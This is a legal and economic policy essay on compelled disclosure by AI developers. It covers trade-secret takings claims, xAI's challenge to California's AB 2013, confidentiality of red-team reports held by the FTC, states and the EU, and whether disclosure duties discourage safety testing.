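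The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto relied on it to challenge the federal pesticide law, which required companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data before they could sell a pesticide. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. The law allowed the EPA to publish much of the data and to consider it when competitors applied to sell similar products.

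The Supreme Court's reasoning had five steps:

1. State law treats a trade secret as property.
2. The Takings Clause protects intangible property as well as land.
3. The owner's main right in a trade secret is to keep others out, and the owner loses that right when the government publishes the secret.
4. The loss is a taking if the owner reasonably expected, on handing over the data, that the government would keep them confidential.
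5. If the taking serves a public purpose, the government may go ahead but must pay.

Most of the case depended on the fourth step because Congress had changed the law twice. The Court divided Monsanto's data into three groups by date.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about confidentiality | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
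| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data that a company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data | No |

In the earliest period, Monsanto had no promise of confidentiality and worked in an industry that the government had long regulated. After 1978, it knew the terms and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell. Only the data submitted between these two periods came with an explicit promise of confidentiality. The Court still would not stop the EPA from publishing that data, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards.

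The judgment suggests that lawmakers should be careful about what they promise AI developers. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the law also keeps trade secrets out of the state's public reports. If California later decided to publish what developers had submitted on that understanding, the developers could compare their position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. A state that announced in advance that it would publish certain test results would have a stronger legal position.

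In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), however, advance notice was not enough. Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to report each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking publication could reduce public health risks. It argued that, as in Monsanto's last period, the companies knew the conditions and could choose whether to sell in the state.

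The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled for the companies. The lead opinion noted that Massachusetts was offering them only permission to keep selling a lawful product. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and publication would make the recipes much easier to copy. In a passage that xAI now quotes, the opinion said a state wanting to destroy such valuable secrets had to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

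*Reilly* would help an AI developer most against a state demand as precise as the one in that case, such as a demand for a list of every dataset in order of its share of the training data. It would help much less against a law that required a general description.

### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, asks for a "high-level summary" of training data. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system that Californians can use, whether or not they pay, and it covers releases since January 2022. The developer must post the summary on its website. The twelve topics that the summary must cover, set out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), amount to the following:

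- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which can be a range, and their types;
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them;
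- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated.

The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence, but Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that it makes no exception for trade secrets. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it under California's general law against unfair competition.

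OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without going to court. xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025 and the next day published a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company feared that California would demand more, so it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case.

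xAI made two arguments under the Takings Clause. The more ambitious was that AB 2013 is a taking in itself, or "per se", because it removes the right to exclude others just as if the state had occupied a piece of land. A court that accepted this would not need to weigh the law's benefits. Hattingh knows of no trade-secret case in which such an argument has succeeded, and notes that publication destroys a secret without handing it to anyone in particular.

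xAI argued in the alternative that AB 2013 is a regulatory taking, a rule so damaging that the state should compensate the owner. Courts judge these claims by the economic harm to the owner, the nature of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. xAI said that it began developing models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and that only its competitors would benefit from the disclosed details.

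If a court followed *Monsanto* on expectations, the strength of xAI's claim would depend on when it released each model. The company released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, before the governor signed the bill in September 2024. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, knowing it would have to describe their training data. But unlike Monsanto, xAI had never submitted its data to the state. California can argue that it never promised xAI confidentiality, and xAI can reply that it never agreed to give up its secrets in return for a licence.

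Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI had standing, or the right to sue, because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. On the takings claim, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he agreed that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him objecting to "generalizations and hypotheticals". PPC Land reports that xAI conceded in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap, and never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way.

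xAI could correct this by describing particular secrets in a document that only the judge and the state's lawyers may read. A harder problem is that its arguments pull against each other. It also claims that AB 2013 is too vague to be constitutional, because nobody can tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. If so, xAI can't easily prove that the law requires it to reveal anything valuable. As Sokhansanj argues, its position would weaken further if California accepted the general summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted.

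A recent precedent also counted against xAI. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Bernal's court, rejected a challenge by the drug makers' association PhRMA to an Oregon drug-pricing law. The law requires manufacturers to report information about some price increases and lets the state publish trade secrets when it considers publication in the public interest. According to a summary of the ruling filed by PhRMA (2026), the court treated the loss of trade secrets as a possible regulatory taking, not a per se taking, and found that none of the usual factors favored the companies. xAI can still argue that drug makers work in a heavily regulated industry and should have expected such rules, whereas AI developers in 2023 had few rules to follow.

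### The compelled-speech claim

xAI's other main argument is that AB 2013 makes it speak against its will. The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, but courts are more tolerant when a business has to give customers facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" services to mention the costs that losing clients might owe. A state can generally require such statements if they are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

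Courts are much stricter when a law makes people take part in a political argument. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made centres opposed to abortion tell clients about the state's free or low-cost abortions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass, under which a state must show that its law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose.

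Bernal thought AB 2013 was closer to a product label. He found that it probably regulates commercial speech, since it helps people choose between models. A patient, for example, might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on medical data. He was inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial, but hesitated to use *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He instead applied the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*, which requires California to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

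On that test, xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes Bernal as saying it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, though he accepted that further evidence might show the summaries to be of little use. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

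His ruling drew on the speech half of the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The majority there held that drug makers' price reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers facts about particular products and did not demand political opinions. It also doubted that every duty to report to a government should count as compelled speech. That makes a speech objection to demands like Alabama's look weaker still. A developer would have a better objection if an agency made it state whether its model's politics were fair.

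### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief argued that California had put forward only "consumer curiosity", which is not a sufficient reason to compel speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Bonta replied that the summaries help people choose between products and are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, might have been expected to side with a company resisting compelled speech. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it instead supports the state and urges a relaxed test for laws that require accurate information about products.

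The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over, and developers must keep publishing summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so xAI could lose the appeal and still win at trial.

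The Ninth Circuit could also uphold the duty to say whether training data include personal information but block the duty to name sources. In another case, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*).

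Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could undermine AI transparency laws across the country. SB 53's exception for trade secrets would make the law easier to defend than AB 2013 against a takings claim, but would not protect it from a ruling on compelled speech.

The Supreme Court may settle some of this first. PhRMA has asked it to review the Oregon ruling, including the question of whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect to keep trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Law360, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

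### Whether published summaries tell the public much

Critics of training-data laws argue that the published summaries are too general to be useful. Popular AI found that OpenAI's and xAI's Californian summaries mostly name broad groups, such as public internet data and material from users. An illustrator can't tell from such a summary whether Grok trained on one of her drawings.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the laws themselves are at fault, because they are meant to protect privacy and copyright but require only descriptions of the data. Outsiders also struggle to check those descriptions. A model may have learned from a book without repeating it, so someone who questions the model can't tell whether the developer left the book off its list.

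Europe's experience has been little better so far. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five summaries published under the EU AI Act, mostly by open-source developers. Only Microsoft's summary, for its Phi model, failed to meet the Act's standard. But in March 2026, before the Commission could enforce the duty to publish, the paper could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

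The criticism also poses a legal problem for California. Accepting general summaries helps the state defend against the takings claim, but if customers learn almost nothing from a summary, it does little to advance the interest on which the state's First Amendment defence depends.

Giving regulators more access than the public would ease this conflict. Shen and colleagues describe several levels of access beyond a written summary. A developer could say on request whether a particular work is in the dataset, provide samples, or open the whole dataset. Full access would badly damage a developer's trade secrets if competitors had it, but would do much less harm if only the AI Office did. Officials could use their Article 91 powers to obtain such access and check whether a published summary is accurate.

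Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators could serve part of the public interest, but warns that people may recognise some risks only after the information is public, as happened with ingredients that later turned out to be toxic. Officials may not think to look for a problem that an outside researcher would notice. This is a good reason to keep public summaries, but it doesn't justify making them detailed enough for a competitor to copy. The illustrator needs a regulator that can search xAI's dataset for her drawing and tell her whether it is there, which doesn't require giving her the full list of sources.

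## What happens to the material once a regulator holds it

A regulator that obtains a developer's secrets has to keep them confidential. Suppose a developer gives the FTC, Alabama and the European Commission a 40-page red-team report. Eight pages contain the exact prompts that get a model already on the market to plan how to break into a company's network. The other pages give success rates and name the managers who read the results.

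Federal and EU law mostly stop officials from publishing the material, although quite a few people outside the agency may still read it. State law is less predictable, and even strict confidentiality rules do little to prevent theft.

### Who can read the report at the FTC

Under *§ 57b–2* of the U.S. Code, the confidentiality section of the FTC Act, the FTC appoints a custodian for documents it compels a developer to hand over when investigating a possible violation. Only authorised FTC staff may read them without the developer's consent, with several exceptions.

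The custodian may give copies to federal or state law enforcement agencies if an official there certifies that the agency will keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. This is a use restriction, a rule that lets an authority see information but limits what it may do with it. The restriction is loose, since a state could still use the report to sue the developer, and federal prosecutors could use it to bring criminal charges. The section does not require the FTC to tell the developer that it has shared the report. A developer that had persuaded Alabama to accept a shortened report might not know that Alabama had received the full one from the FTC.

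Foreign agencies face stricter conditions. With some exceptions, they must be investigating fraud, deception or something substantially similar. The European Commission would struggle to describe a case about systemic risk that way, so it would usually have to ask the developer for the material.

The FTC cannot use the FTC Act's confidentiality rules to withhold a developer's material from Congress. If a committee requests material that the developer has marked confidential, the agency must notify the developer immediately, but the rules give the developer no right to object. Members of Congress could then make the material public. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected his conduct at the meeting.

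If the FTC sues, its lawyers can use the report as evidence. The developer can ask the judge to seal it, and would probably succeed for the eight pages on the attack. It would have more trouble sealing the success rates, because US courts presume that the public may see the evidence they rely on. Confidential documents can also become public by accident. In 2023, during the FTC's case against Microsoft's purchase of a games publisher, documents about unannounced Xbox consoles appeared on a court website. The FTC said that Microsoft had uploaded them by mistake.

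After the case, the developer can ask for its documents back, but the FTC may keep the copies it has made, so the right to their return is of almost no use for digital files.

An FTC employee who leaked the report could go to prison for up to a year and would have to be removed from their job. The Trade Secrets Act (*Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code) makes it a crime for federal staff to reveal a company's trade secrets, processes or operations unless the law authorises it. The act does not apply to state officials. TRAC, a group that tracks federal prosecutions, counted two cases under the act in the 2026 fiscal year (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*). The number may be low because leaks are rare or because investigators seldom discover who was responsible.

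### Freedom-of-information requests

A journalist or a competitor could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records. The FTC could refuse without considering the report's contents, because the FTC Act exempts from disclosure anything a company supplies under compulsion in an investigation of a possible violation, or volunteers to avoid compulsion.

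This exemption does not cover the special reports that the FTC collects for general industry studies. The developer has to mark those as confidential. If the FTC disagrees, it must give at least ten days' notice before disclosing the document, and the developer can ask a court to stop it. The dispute would then mostly be about what counts as a trade secret or confidential commercial information. Exemption 4 of FOIA protects the same kinds of information at every federal agency.

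Before 2019, most courts treated information that companies had to submit as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money individual shops received through the food-stamp programme. The trial judge ordered the figures released because, although they might help competing grocers, he did not think the harm would be substantial. The Supreme Court reversed because "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

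The ruling helps AI developers because the success rate of an attack can be confidential even though it is a weak trade secret. The developer must also show that the rate is commercial information, a term the D.C. Circuit has read broadly enough to include safety studies of artificial lenses for the eye.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act requires a government assurance of confidentiality, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider whether one was given. An agency can give the assurance expressly or by implication, such as by a long history of protecting similar records. If the agency has announced that it will publish the information, the developer loses the exemption's protection by handing it over. A developer should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality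 before volunteering a report to a federal agency.

Since 2016, an agency that withholds information under Exemption 4 has also needed to foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. That harm should be easy to show for a working attack and harder to show for an old test score. Exemption 4 only permits withholding, but the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids federal staff to release what the exemption covers.

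### State records laws

Alabama's copy of the report has less certain protection. The state's records law exempts security information whose release could endanger the public, which probably covers the eight pages on the attack. Courts have also exempted information that officials received in confidence, but Alabama promised no confidentiality in its subpoena to OpenAI. A developer that received a similar subpoena would find it harder to use that exemption for the other 32 pages, so it should try to negotiate a confidentiality agreement before handing anything over.

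California makes it a misdemeanour for a state official to reveal confidential business information from subpoenaed material, except in court and a few other settings. The state's public-records law also exempts the attorney general's investigation files from disclosure.

The state AI laws add little protection for a subpoenaed report, because their exemptions mostly cover documents created under those laws. The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

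| Document held by the state | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Safety report by an employee | Exempt | No specific exemption | Exempt |
| Unredacted audit report and auditor's notes | No audit required | No audit required | Exempt |
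| Red-team report obtained by subpoena | No specific exemption | No specific exemption | No specific exemption |

An auditor's notes about the red-team report would therefore be exempt in Illinois, but the report itself would need protection from another law.

California, Illinois and New York can all pass incident reports to other authorities. Officials in California and Illinois must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security. New York officials may consider those risks but don't have to. New York exempts the forwarded copy from its own public records law, but it can't require another state to exempt it.

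### The European Commission's file

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. It protects trade secrets, source code and security interests. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", slightly stronger wording for a provider than the "necessary" in Article 91. They must also protect the data against cyberattacks and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

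Article 78 leaves in place any duty to give information to national prosecutors. It also lets the Commission share confidential material, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately. Members of the public can request documents under a separate EU regulation. In competition cases, EU courts presume that releasing an investigation file would harm the companies and the inquiry. The Commission would probably rely on the same presumption for AI files, but no court appears to have ruled on whether it applies.

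The European Commission may show the report to outside experts it appoints to test the model. Article 3 of its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires it to assess their security arrangements first. The experts must maintain those arrangements throughout their appointment, and EU law binds them to secrecy even after it ends. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect the material, but the regulation sets no fine.

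A rival developer's advisers may also get to read the report. Suppose the Commission uses it in a case against the rival, to show that the rival should have known about this kind of attack. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, Article 8 lets the rival request access to the file. The rival itself receives the documents cited in the findings, without their confidential parts. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the complete file if the rival has named them to the Commission in advance.

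These advisers may not show the confidential material to their client or use it for anything except the case and related proceedings. If one of them takes a job with the client or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation, both the adviser and the client must tell the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have access to the documents, but a technical expert could easily remember how the attack works. The Commission can prevent copying by making advisers read the report at its own premises, though they could still remember what they read. In exceptional cases, it can withhold the eight pages if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the second developer's need to see them for its defence.

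The first developer can protect the secrets in its report by identifying them, but a blanket claim of confidentiality isn't enough. Under Article 9, the Commission may set a deadline for the developer to justify each claim, supply a version without the secrets and briefly describe each redaction. If the developer does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A lawyer and an engineer might mark 40 pages in an afternoon, but hundreds of thousands of transcripts would take far longer, which is another reason for a developer to negotiate sending only a sample.

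If the Commission rejects a claim, the developer has one week to object. The Commission can then decide to disclose the information anyway, but must wait at least another week after notifying the developer. The developer could use that time to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision.

Articles 8 and 9 concern formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission does not appear to have opened any such proceedings when it sent its requests in August, so how it handles the answers to those requests depends mainly on Article 78.

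### Breaches at regulators

The Commission detected signs of an attack on its network on 22 October 2026, less than two weeks after the news that it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems for more than ten days.

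On 19 November Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff broadly. By 23 November the Commission was warning users of its EU Academy website about a data leak (ABC News, *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack*, 2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* that the attackers exposed names and email addresses. None of these reports suggests that the attackers reached the AI Office's files, but the investigation was still open when Regnier spoke.

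Hackers have stolen material that companies gave other regulators in confidence. In 2020 attackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. Some appeared online the following month, and the agency said someone had altered them first. In 2016 hackers entered the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and read companies' financial results before publication. The SEC said traders used the information to make more than $4 million.

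Officials can also expose data by accident. In 2022 the California Department of Justice, which served one of the subpoenas on OpenAI, published personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns.

Sharing makes a breach more likely because each recipient has to protect its own copy. If each authority holding the report had a 1% chance of losing it each year and kept it for three years, the total risk with one holder would be about 3%. If the FTC gave copies to the 42 states in New York's investigation, the chance that at least one of the 43 holders lost the report would be 1 − 0.99¹²⁹, or about 73%. The 1% is an assumption, and breaches at different states may not be independent. Still, a developer has good reason to ask the FTC who else will receive a copy.

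### Copying, inspection and controlled access

A regulator can reduce the danger by leaving the most sensitive material with the developer. The U.S. Code already allows this for the FTC. A company must make documents available for inspection and copying at its main place of business, unless it and the FTC agree on another location. Companies usually send copies instead. The FTC's regulation normally requires digital delivery, but the agency can set separate conditions for access to a model.

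The table compares four ways to handle the red-team report.

| Method | What the regulator can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy on the regulator's systems | The whole report, at any time and alongside other developers' reports | A thief would also get the attack |
| Copy without the eight pages | How often the attack worked, who knew and what they did | The regulator must rely on the developer's description of the attack |
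| Inspection at the developer's office | The full report, and whether the redacted copy is accurate | Inspectors have limited time, and the developer can watch what they read |
| Controlled access to the model | Whether the attack works and whether a repair has stopped it | The model's answers don't show what staff knew |

For this report, the regulator could take the 32 less sensitive pages, read the other eight at the developer's office and try the attack through controlled access. It could take the full copy once the developer had fixed the flaw and the prompts no longer worked. The FTC would need the developer's agreement to try the attack this way.

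A regulator that leaves documents with the developer can detect later changes by recording a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes even one character, a hash of the new version will almost certainly be different. The hash doesn't prove that the original report was honest.

Inspection works badly if the developer's rules are too strict. The Illinois General Assembly allows large developers to make auditors read material on company premises and to restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to explain a finding months later, and the state will struggle to check it. METR's researchers had somewhat better terms at OpenAI's offices because they could publish some excerpts from what they read.

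The EU AI Act already limits copying of some other AI material. When police or immigration authorities provide certain high-risk AI systems, the technical documents must stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read or copy them. For high-risk systems generally, national authorities may see source code only if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient, according to the text of Article 74 reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Neither rule applies to the Commission's access to general-purpose models, but a provider could cite both rules when asking the Commission to inspect its most sensitive files without copying them.

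The case for inspecting material without copying it is strongest for model weights. If an attack on a hosted model leaks, the developer can often change the model so that the attack stops working, but it can't change a stolen copy of the weights that someone is running on other computers. An evaluator can use the developer's own servers for most tests that need the weights. The regulator would need its own copy only if it had good reason to think that the developer was interfering with the tests or had supplied a different model.

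## The argument that compelled disclosure discourages safety testing

Even if a regulator keeps a developer's secrets safe, the developer may regret running a test that exposed a fault, because without the test it would have had no report to hand over. Economists have worried about this problem with ordinary products for decades. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) notes that disclosure duties would be self-defeating if they discouraged firms from learning about risks, because firms would then have little to disclose.

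Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers can choose how much safety testing to do.
2. Bad results will reach the authorities.
3. A fault costs a developer more if the developer knew about it.
4. Developers therefore test less.
5. The public loses more from the missing tests than it gains from what authorities learn.

The first four premises only predict how developers will behave. Someone could accept all of them and still support compelled disclosure.

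### Optional tests and uncertain demands

The argument depends on developers being free to skip tests, but that freedom is limited. The EU AI Act already requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. Even without a legal requirement, engineers have to try to get past a safeguard to find out whether it works.

But a law that requires testing rarely specifies every test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Similarly, no law required OpenAI to run ExploitGym with the safeguards switched off. A developer can often meet its legal duty without running the tests most likely to embarrass it, which are the most important ones for this argument.

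The assumption that bad results will reach the authorities is weaker. Most investigations follow an incident or a complaint, and a developer that repairs a fault in time may never face either. If it does receive a demand, it can negotiate a narrower one or claim privilege for some of the documents.

However, the developer has to decide whether to test before it knows who will ask for the results. Alabama's request 16, for example, covers tests that OpenAI ran long before anyone was investigating. Some reporting duties, such as California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, don't depend on an incident. A developer can't assume that a bad result will stay private or that it will be disclosed.

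### What it costs to know about a fault

A fault can cost a developer more if the developer knew about it. Florida has sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing risks it knew about. A pre-release report of such a fault would help the European Commission prove the intent or negligence it needs to impose a fine. US courts can award punitive damages against a company that consciously ignored a danger.

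A developer that avoids testing can also be held liable, because a court deciding whether it was negligent may ask which tests a careful developer would have run. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so knowing about a fault doesn't increase what it owes and gives it a chance to prevent the harm. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises earlier work by Shavell, who found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks. Under negligence, the incentive depends on the details of the rule, such as whether it takes account of a company's failure to find out.

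Still, it is usually easier to show a jury a damning report than to prove that a developer should have run a test it never ran. Courts have few settled standards for deciding which tests an AI developer needed to run. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that liability insurance can also make ignorance more attractive. A company may do better to stay uninformed and insure against the average risk than to investigate and possibly learn that its own activity is unusually dangerous and expensive to make safe. This strategy doesn't work for penalties that insurance can't cover.

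### When testing stops paying

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $2 million and reliably finds a particular fault. There is a 10% chance that the model has the fault, which would cost the developer $100 million if it missed it and $20 million to fix. On average, testing is worth

0.1 × (100 − 20) − 2 = $6 million.

Now suppose that disclosure adds a cost, D, whenever the developer finds a fault, even if it then fixes it. D might include legal fees, fines and lost sales. In millions of dollars, testing is now worth

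0.1 × (100 − 20 − D) − 2,

so it pays only while D is below $60 million.

D, the expected cost of disclosure, also depends on how likely disclosure is. If disclosure would cost the developer $160 million but has a one-in-four chance, D is $40 million and the developer still gains $2 million on average by testing. If disclosure were certain, D would be $160 million and the developer would lose $10 million on average by testing.

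A developer would drop tests for unlikely faults first, because it pays for every test but seldom finds anything. With the other figures unchanged, the limit on D falls quickly:

| Chance that the model has the fault | Testing pays while D is below |
|---|---|
| 20% | $70 million |
| 10% | $60 million |
| 5% | $40 million |
| 2.5% | Zero: testing only breaks even without disclosure |

Some rare faults could do far more than $100 million of damage. If missing the fault in the last row would cost the developer $1 billion, testing would be worthwhile as long as D was below $900 million. But a start-up with $50 million in the bank could not pay $1 billion, so it has much less reason to look for the fault.

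A penalty for failing to test, by contrast, encourages testing. If the law penalizes a developer for a fault that it missed because it didn't test, the limit on D rises from $60 million to $60 million plus N, where N is the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. D is weighted by probability in the same way. If N were $50 million, the developer would keep testing until D reached $110 million. A developer might escape the penalty, though, by running a token test.

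D can include help to competitors as well as legal costs. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability and can warn the public. Because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, a rival can take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and may speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

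In Ding's model, adding a confidential way to report dangers can greatly reduce how often a public warning makes the rival speed up. A regulator that keeps test results secret should therefore remove much of this harm from D. The laboratory in the model has already run its test, so the model doesn't show whether it would have tested less.

The effect on testing depends largely on whether the developer pays the extra penalty, D, for faults it has repaired. Suppose it pays D only if it finds a fault and releases the model without fixing it. In the example, it would spend $20 million on the repair rather than risk $100 million plus D, so it would never pay D, and testing would still be worth $6 million. The same is true of any fault that was worth testing for without the penalty, because the developer would test only if the repair cost less than $80 million, and it would then choose to repair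 the fault.

By this reasoning, Alabama's demand for records of the July intrusion should discourage testing much less than its demand for every evaluation of advanced hacking ability, because the second demand also covers faults that OpenAI found and fixed. The distinction is less clear when repairs don't work reliably, as often happens with AI models. A developer that tried to remove a fault and only partly succeeded could appear to have knowingly left it in place.

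### Why silence may look like bad news

Customers may also draw conclusions from what a developer doesn't publish. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that this can lead firms to disclose their quality even when no law requires it. Economists call this process unravelling, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains it.

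Suppose five developers have measured how often their models help a hacker, with results of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Customers know the five results but not which developer has which. If everyone stays silent, customers assume the average, 6%, for each developer, so the developer with 2% gains by publishing. The average for the other four is then 7%, so the developer with 4% publishes too. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and customers can work out that its result is 10%.

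If customers assumed the worst about any silent developer, developers would have little reason to fear a duty to disclose to them. But Dranove and Jin list conditions for this that real markets often fail to meet: disclosure has to be free, customers have to pay attention and draw the right conclusion from silence, and every seller has to know its own quality. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, adds that customers have to know when a seller is withholding something.

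When testing is optional, buyers often can't tell whether a silent developer has tested its model. Suppose five developers have scores of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, where lower is better, and five others haven't run the test, but their models would also average 6%. If the developers with 2%, 4% and 6% publish, the seven remaining models would average about 6.9%. The developers with 8% and 10% gain by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish them from developers that don't know their results. Polinsky and Shavell use this reasoning to explain why voluntary disclosure won't reveal all the bad results.

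### How a duty to disclose changes the decision to test

A duty to disclose prevents firms from hiding bad results in this way, but Polinsky and Shavell show that it also makes testing less valuable to them. A firm that tests can no longer keep a bad result quiet, and a firm that hasn't tested looks better than before because customers no longer suspect it of hiding one. In the example, they would assume that an untested model scores 6% rather than 6.9%.

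Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had reached a starker result. In their model, a seller tests and discloses the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test if it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, customers assume that a silent seller is hiding something, which gives it a reason to test and publish. Under a mandate, the seller can choose not to test, and customers will believe that it has no results to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell describe testing in that model as free, so the seller isn't skipping the test to save money.

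Mandatory disclosure can benefit the public even if it leads firms to test less. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society, but they could not find simple conditions that determine which. Mandatory disclosure lets customers see bad results that firms would otherwise withhold. Under voluntary disclosure, more firms test and customers see more good results, which help them choose safe products they might otherwise have avoided. Under strict liability, the choice between the rules makes no difference because customers know that the firm will compensate them for any harm.

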